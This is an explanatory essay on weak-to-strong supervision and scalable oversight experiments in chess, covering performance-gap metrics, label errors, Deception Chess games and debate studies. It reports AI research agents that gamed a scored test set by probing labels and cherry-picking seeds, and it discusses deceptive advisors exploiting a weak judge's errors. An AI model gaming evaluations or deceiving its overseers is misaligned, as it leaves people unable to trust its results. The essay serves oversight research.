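PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. With 10,000 test positions, the margin of error in the example is about 0.04 either way, treating the three scores as independent. If the scores were 45, 46.2 and 48 per cent, the PGR would again be 0.4, but the margin of error would also be about 0.4. These margins account only for the choice of test positions. Training each network several times with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary between runs.

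The PGR also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the supervisor's moves lose 6 percentage points of winning chances on average, the student's 3 and the ceiling's 2. The PGR is then (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 0.75, but the same three players could have a PGR of 0.4 on best-move accuracy. This would happen if the student avoided blunders but often picked the second-best move.

When several supervisors label the data, the experimenter should also compare the student with the best of them. Li and Cai show that beating the pooled labels, beating the best single supervisor and matching the strong ceiling do not imply one another.

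Scores on a hidden test set can leak information about it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of AI agents look for better weak-to-strong training methods on a set of chatbot preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days.

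The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing the answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Limiting the number of submissions stopped these exploits only when the limit was extremely low.

The leading method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, so leaked labels don't fully explain the improvement. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise. They recommend testing new methods on entirely new datasets. This is easy in chess because people play new games on Lichess every day and Stockfish can label them.

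### When the gold labels are wrong

Errors in the gold labels affect the ceiling twice, because the ceiling model is both trained and scored on those labels. ChessBench's 50-millisecond searches are too short for gold labels. Ruoss and colleagues also didn't clear Stockfish's memory of earlier searches between moves from the same position, so the moves it examined later got somewhat more accurate values. For a new gold set, the experimenter should clear the memory before each position and have Stockfish compare all the moves in one long search.

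A good way to check the labels is to compare them across equivalent positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gave Leela and Stockfish pairs of positions that should have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. Both engines sometimes gave the two positions different values. If an engine's best move in a position doesn't match its best move in the mirror image, the experimenter should search both positions for longer or accept either move.

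When several moves are equally good, ChessBench arbitrarily labels one of them the best. If two moves tie for best in 20 per cent of positions and the gold label is one of them chosen at random, even a perfect player will match only 90 per cent of the labels. A better rule is to count a move as correct if it lowers the winning chances by less than, say, one percentage point. The same rule should apply to the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

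ChessBench gives every forced checkmate the same value, so a move that mates quickly ties with one that mates slowly. The move it labels best may therefore be the slower mate, and a supervisor that chooses the faster one would be counted as wrong. Stockfish reports the number of moves to mate, so the experimenter can store that number and decide whether to prefer faster mates.

The last problem arises when the student has learned from the engine that grades it. If a ChessBench network is the student and Stockfish supplies the gold labels, the student has in effect already seen many of the answers. It may score well because it shares Stockfish's tendencies, including its errors, so a high PGR would be poor evidence of what it learned from the weak labels.

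Using a student with no Stockfish training avoids most of this. The experimenter can also grade the same moves with a second engine, such as Leela, and see whether the PGR changes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* found that Stockfish needs to examine about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela's strength at 400. Both engines need far larger searches to produce gold labels.

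Smaller games avoid this problem because exact solvers can tell whether a move keeps a win. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses two such games, Connect Four and Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. The AlphaZero-style players achieved strong results but missed some of the moves that perfect play requires. A strong engine used as the judge would have missed any of those errors that it also made. These games are useful for checking how much imperfect gold labels matter, though they probably lack anything like Maia's supply of human games.

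### The chess puzzles of 2023

Burns and colleagues ran the first well-known weak-to-strong experiment in chess. Their supervisors and students were language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. The pretraining data for all the models included chess games, but only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The task was to predict the first move of a Lichess puzzle's solution, given the moves that led to the position.

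Each supervisor was fine-tuned on 50,000 puzzles with gold labels, then labelled another 50,000 with its most likely move. The student learned from those labels for five passes through the data. Training was not stopped early. A separate 5,000 puzzles formed the test set.

PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose as the supervisor grew, and exceeded 40 per cent for some supervisor-student pairs that were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

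Some of that fall may come from how PGR is calculated. If a student stays at 57 per cent while its ceiling rises from 75 to 85, PGR drops from 0.4 to 0.3 even though the student is no worse. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy was roughly flat across student sizes. But the accuracy curves seemed to bend downwards for the largest students, so the larger size may have reduced accuracy in some cases.

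Agreement between student and supervisor fell as the student grew, so better imitation of errors is unlikely to explain why the larger models did poorly. Very weak labels may have been too poor a guide to what the task was, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

Because small gaps worked better than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several steps, which they call bootstrapping. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled puzzles for a larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes. Each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles. Bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

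Bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences. EleutherAI later tried a related idea on language tasks, training a new copy of the student on labels from the first copy, and found no consistent improvement.

These supervisors were small language models trained on puzzles with gold labels, not chess players of known rating. Burns and colleagues measured the gaps between models by pretraining compute, which is only a rough proxy for chess skill.

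A graded set of supervisors would allow cleaner tests. An experimenter could keep the student and positions fixed and change only the supervisor's rating, from 1300 to 1550 to 1800. If PGR rises with the supervisor's rating, the student's size can't be the reason. Comparing Maia-3 with a weakened Stockfish of the same label accuracy, as suggested earlier, would test the effect of different errors.

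Burns and colleagues tried something like this second test on language tasks. They made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors, and the students' results varied widely. In a simpler version, students did much better than their supervisor when its errors were random, but hardly better when its errors were easy to imitate. Nobody appears to have repeated this with chess players that make human-like errors.

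The puzzles were also an unusual sample of chess positions. Each has a winning or saving move that stands out from the rest, while many ordinary positions have several acceptable moves. The supervisors might have given better or worse labels for positions from whole games.

### Later experiments

Few studies have followed this one in chess. In 2025 and 2026, apparently nobody published an experiment in which a rated engine or a Maia network labelled positions for a stronger student. (The ChessFormer models of Zhang and colleagues learned from the games of low-rated people, but they had no single supervisor.)

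*Trust Functions* (2026) is the closest successor and again uses small language models to label Lichess puzzles. It adds a filter for the labels. A small network estimates from the supervisor's internal state whether each move is right, and the student trains on the moves with the highest estimates.

The study reports the share of the improvement from gold labels that each student recovered, measured from the student's score before training, which was zero on the puzzles. PGR is measured from the supervisor's score instead, so the table below converts the results to PGR. The supervisor was OLMo2-1B for the OLMo2 students and Qwen3-0.6B for the Qwen3 students, where "B" stands for billions of parameters.

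| Student | Supervisor | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Gold labels | PGR, unfiltered | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0.89 | 1.03 |
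| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 | 1.13 |

The starting point makes a large difference for OLMo2. Without filtering, the 13B student recovers 70 per cent by the study's measure, but its PGR is 0.38.

In the Qwen3 results, a supervisor that solved only 6.9 per cent of the test puzzles trained a student that solved 38.1 per cent. The supervisor's wrong moves may have been scattered enough for the student to average them out. The student also had a low score to match, because even with gold labels the largest Qwen3 student solved only about 40 per cent of the puzzles.

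Filtering changes the mix of puzzles as well as the accuracy of the labels, because the filter favoured easier puzzles. Training on unfiltered labels sampled to match the filtered set's mix of difficulty improved the 1.7B and 4B students by about 2.7 points each, but made the two larger students slightly worse. Easier puzzles therefore explain part of the benefit of filtering, but only for the small students.

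The choice of puzzles also explains most of why the student scored above the original ceiling. The 14B student scored 43.6 per cent when it was trained on the same filtered puzzles with gold labels. Using that score as the ceiling lowers the PGR from 1.13 to 1.01, so weak labels did about as well as gold ones on the same puzzles.

About 95 per cent of the filtered labels matched the official puzzle answers, but some of those answers were doubtful. Where the two differed, Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move as equally good or better, and many of those moves led to checkmate. Replacing the differing labels with the official answers lowered the scores of all four larger Qwen3 students by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

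Training the filter requires gold labels, which came from a separate set of puzzles of the same kind. That is more help than the student had in the 2023 experiment. In the real oversight problem, people would have to find trustworthy labels for easier tasks and hope that the filter still worked on harder ones.

*Trust Functions* also reused the bootstrapping idea, in which each student becomes the next supervisor. Working up through the model sizes raised the 14B student's score only from 38.1 to 39.1 per cent without the filter, but from 44.1 to 48.2 per cent with it. A single step from a filtered 8B supervisor gave 46.1 per cent, so the intermediate steps helped even when a fairly strong supervisor was available.

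## Weak players who judge or follow stronger advisors

A weak player can also supervise without labelling training data. Stronger players recommend moves, and the weak player decides whose advice to take. People will often be in this position with advanced AI, when they ask for help with a problem they can't solve and must decide whether to trust the answer.

According to *Playing Chess With the Devil*, people far below master strength have chosen between the suggestions of several chess programs and beaten those same programs playing alone. But all of those programs were designed to win, and choosing well is harder when an advisor's advice is meant to make the player lose.

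### Deception Chess

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a chess experiment on whether people could leave alignment research to AI systems they can't trust. Zane, a member of the forum LessWrong, organised it. In Zane's version, a weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three players who are better than both. One advisor wants the weak player to win and the other two want the weak player to lose, but the weak player doesn't know which advisor is which.

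*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The weak player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US federation scale and the advisors 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a Chess.com bot that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Against an opponent rated about 400 points higher, Alex would normally expect to score nine points in a hundred games.

Alex won after two and a half hours of discussion in a text chat, but then gave a 70 per cent chance that Aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest advisor. Aphyer had planned to give good advice early on and betray Alex later, but the bot's position collapsed first. At move 21 Zane, the honest advisor, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so invented a danger that the queen would be trapped, and Alex played something else. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had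 steered Alex away from a move that might have lost the game.

In the second game the weak player was new to chess, the bot had a nominal rating of 1400, and the advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The newcomer misread the notation at least once and played the wrong pawn move. At move 22, with time running out, one of the deceivers suggested taking a rook with the knight. The honest advisor insisted this was a horrible blunder. The newcomer took the rook immediately, lost the queen, and was checkmated twelve moves later.

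Afterwards the newcomer was sure that this deceiver had been lying and, on learning that there were two liars, named the second with 90 per cent confidence. The newcomer therefore lost despite ending up with the right suspicions, while the other player won despite trusting the wrong advisor. An experiment should measure spotting liars and choosing good moves separately, because they are different skills.

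Alex had concentrated on comparing the moves and had not tried to test the advisors. Alex reported that judging a suggested move was much easier than finding one, though probably not across a larger gap in skill. Aphyer thought the deception had been too clumsy to show much about superhuman AI. Zane found the first result mildly hopeful and the second more worrying. The newcomer could not follow lines beyond a move or two, so the advisors had to argue from general strategy, where the honest one found it harder to make a case. Zane never organised a third game.

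### Communication, noise and hindsight

Zane saw the notation confusion as a flaw in the second game. One commenter disagreed, because people who rely on AI for alignment research will also misread things and make elementary mistakes. A good advisor should help prevent this. Another replied that a complete novice would lose even with three honest advisors. Both are right, which is a reason to run control games in which every advisor is honest. If the novice loses those too, the losses have little to do with deception.

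Two games are also too few to support much of a conclusion. A player with a 9 per cent chance of winning each game would win at least four of ten games less than 1 per cent of the time, so ten games could reveal a large benefit from advice. But at the pace of the first game, ten games would take four people about 25 hours. Commenters suggested using shorter games or single positions.

Using single positions instead of whole games also removes hindsight. During a game, the weak player can see how each suggestion turns out and adjust their trust in the advisors. With a dangerous AI system, there may be no second chance after the first bad suggestion. The commenter who raised this point thought learning from results would be very valuable in real research, but wanted to know whether debate adds anything to it.

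In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane planned such a test, which would show players anonymous advice on positions with one clearly best move. Most of the puzzles would be positional rather than tactical, because players can often check a tactical solution by calculating it.

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tried two positions on forum readers and wrote the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive advisor. In one, a reader with a self-estimated Chess.com rating of about 1450 questioned both advisors at length, then trusted the deceptive one with 75 per cent confidence. The honest advisor's move kept a two-pawn advantage, while the deceptive advisor's move led to a two-pawn disadvantage. The reader had set several traps for the advisors but had never asked about the capture that refuted the bad move. Even with the engine's analysis, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning after six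 moves by each side.

A reader of the other debate correctly guessed the stronger move because it looked less human, and so was probably an engine's choice. The design can therefore leak which move is stronger. Willis also conceded that the two moves in that position were too close in strength for a good test.

### A graded model in place of the person

Another commenter proposed starting with a simpler experiment, without deception or explanations. The commenter would play with one engine as advisor, then with a series of stronger ones, and then with two engines at once without knowing which was which. In some versions the engines would give only their top moves and scores, and in others they would also give their lines of play. Someone who could tell the two advisors apart should play nearly as well as with the better one alone. The main question was whether it is easier to distinguish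 an 1800-rated advisor from a 2100-rated one, or a 2700 from a 3300. The commenter also wondered whether people would side with the worse advisor because it was closer to their own level and so would agree with them more often.

The same comment suggested automating the person by letting a fairly weak engine choose between the recommendations. A version with the players from earlier sections could work like this:

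1. Fix the judge, for example Maia-3 at a rating of 1500, using its value output and no search.
2. Take two advisors of measured strength, say 1800 and 2300, and collect positions where they recommend different moves.
3. Play each move on a copy of the board. The judge evaluates both positions and picks the one that gives the opponent the lower chance of winning.
4. Have the gold engine decide which move was better, and set aside pairs it can't separate.
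5. Repeat with stronger advisors, then with a wider gap between the two.

Steps 1 to 4 give the share of disagreements in which the judge picks the better move. Choosing at random would score 50 per cent. Always following the stronger advisor is a more demanding baseline. If that advisor has the better move in 70 per cent of disagreements, a judge that is right 65 per cent of the time can tell good moves from bad, but it would score higher by identifying the stronger advisor and always following it.

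A simple model predicts how the judge's accuracy should behave. Suppose the better move is worth d percentage points more in winning chances, and the judge's evaluation of each position has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The judge then picks the better move with probability

P = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ at 10 points:

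| Difference between the moves | Judge picks the better one |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 53% |
| 5 points | 64% |
| 10 points | 76% |
| 20 points | 92% |

Two very strong advisors seldom give advice that differs much in quality, so the judge's accuracy should fall towards 50 per cent as both improve, even if the judge evaluates positions as well as before. A wrong choice also loses less, so it makes sense to report the winning chances lost as well as the accuracy.

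A few positions still matter a lot. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), a strong engine's help with one well-chosen move raised a weaker engine's score from 0.51 to between 0.66 and 0.71. The test set should include enough of these critical positions to measure the judge's accuracy on them separately.

A deceptive advisor can look for the judge's errors and exploit them. Suppose a position has ten bad moves, each 20 points worse than the honest advisor's move. If the deceiver recommends one at random, the judge picks the honest move 92 per cent of the time. If the deceiver knows the judge's evaluations and recommends the bad move that the judge overrates most, the figure drops to about 66 per cent. A judge that does well with honest but mediocre advisors may therefore do badly against a hostile one.

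The commenter had several doubts about the proposal. Strong players draw more often at a given rating gap, so it would be hard to tell whether a judge had missed a difference or there was no difference that mattered. Ratings above human level are hard to calibrate. Weak engines also tend to be weak in ways that people aren't. Using Maia as the judge reduces this last problem at club level, but how well its value output imitates people's judgement of a position needs a separate check. The commenter mainly doubted that any result would change anyone's mind about the important questions in AI risk, and had little interest in running the experiment.

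*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures something similar in other games, modelling the chance of successful oversight as a function of the Elo gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. It also separates the gap in general ability from the gap at the oversight task, much as a chess judge's playing rating differs from its skill at choosing between moves. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games tested at a fixed gap, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

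### Choosing between Maia and Leela

The closest thing to this experiment in chess comes from Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*. They made a team of Maia-1900 and a Leela network, both without search. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a manager chose. The first team paired Maia with a Leela network of about the same strength and played 1,000 games against a shallow version of Stockfish:

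| Who chose the move | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Manager: Stockfish searching to depth 1 | 0.478 |
| Manager: Stockfish, best result at any depth up to 15 | 0.501 |
| Manager: a network trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Manager: an approximate oracle | 0.799 |

Searching deeper made Stockfish a much better player but only a slightly better manager. At depth 15 it would have scored 0.942 playing by itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to.

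The trained network did better, even though it saw only the position and not the recommended moves. It had learned from games continued after each player's choice which player to trust in a given position. The oracle could simulate both players and the opponent, so no real manager could match it, but its score shows how far the others fell short.

The benefit disappeared as the players became less equal. With a somewhat stronger Leela network, both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone, and this time Stockfish did better than the trained network. With the two strongest Leela networks, neither manager beat Leela alone, although the oracle still did.

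The chess-playing managers here were probably at least as strong as the players they chose between, so the experiment doesn't test a weak judge with strong advisors. It does suggest recording, in such a test, how well the judge knows its advisors and who has to continue the game after the advice.

### When the weaker partner has to continue

Hamade and colleagues studied that second question in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). A strong engine and a weak Maia partner share one side of a game against a team of Leela and another Maia partner. Partners can't discuss anything. In the tag team format, a coin toss before each turn decides which partner moves. In the hand and brain format, the engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses the move with it.

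Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine that take the weak partner into account. One includes Maia's likely moves in its search, another chooses the move with the best expected outcome over the next few moves, and the third learned by playing alongside Maia. All three are weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, but they beat it when both sides had weak partners. In hand and brain, the second and third kinds scored about 55 to 57 per cent against Leela, which equals a rating advantage of only 35 to 50 points.

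An invented tag-team position shows how the strongest move can be the wrong one for the team. Move X gives a 90 per cent chance of winning if the team follows it with one precise move, and 30 per cent otherwise. Leela always finds the precise move and Maia finds it 40 per cent of the time, so if Maia plays next, the chance of winning after X is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54 per cent. Each partner is equally likely to play next, so the average for X is (90 + 54)/2 = 72 per cent. Move Y gives 75 per cent whoever plays next, so the team should choose Y. Leela would choose X, because it evaluates moves as if it will always play next.

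The kind of weakness mattered as well as the amount. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of equal rating, the engines tuned to Maia lost their advantage. This result is some of the best evidence that weak players with the same rating aren't interchangeable in oversight experiments.

These results mean that "the better move" can have two meanings for a judge of advice. The gold engine rates each move on the assumption that strong play follows. If the judge has to continue the game alone, an honest advisor may do better to recommend a simpler move. In the first Deception Chess game, Zane suggested a pawn push that led to a simple win, but everyone distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice. Zane later wondered whether recommending less suspicious moves would have helped Alex more. An experiment with a graded judge could score the same choices both ways,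 by using the gold engine and by letting the judge play on.

### Judging explanations

In all of these engine experiments, the weaker player responds to moves and positions. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge weighs their arguments to decide between them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate helps judges reach correct answers, using 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent when judging alone to 57.6 per cent after reading a debate. When a single model argued for one answer and the person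 could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

Most of the language models gained little or nothing:

| Judge, with no beliefs added | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The larger models started far above the people, so they had less room to improve. But the results were still mixed when Carro and colleagues lowered the models' accuracy to about half by instructing them to hold a true or false belief about the topic beforehand. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent and left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged.

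*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weak language models as stand-ins for human judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. When everyone had the same information, it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Chess fits the second case, since the judge sees the whole board and lacks only skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a narrower task, in which a weak judge rewards a stronger model's answer after seeing a critic's argument.

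Warnings can affect language models in ways an experimenter doesn't intend. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that telling a team of chess-playing models that one of them might be misleading the others made the team play worse, even when none of them was.

A graded chess model can't replace the judge in any of these debates. Maia has no input for an explanation, so it can't question an advisor about an ignored capture, detect an evasive answer, or be misled by a confident story about a trapped queen. Aphyer's invented danger would have had no effect on it. Maia is therefore a clean measure of how well a weak player evaluates moves, but it leaves out how explanations can help or mislead that player.

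Advisors can still give the model part of an argument as moves. Each advisor could submit a line of play, the other advisor could replace any reply in it with a better one, and the judge would evaluate the final position. This would have helped Willis's reader, who never asked about the refuting capture, because the honest advisor could have played it. But this method only helps if the line reaches a position that the judge evaluates correctly, and general plans such as "keep the centre closed" can't be expressed as a line of moves.

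A later comment on Deception Chess suggested filling all five roles with language models that have access to chess engines of different strengths. Such a judge could read explanations and check them with a 1500-rated engine. But the engine's rating would no longer describe the judge's strength, because a persuasive advisor might talk the judge out of a correct evaluation. An experimenter could measure how often that happens by showing the judge the same pairs of moves with and without the advisors' explanations.
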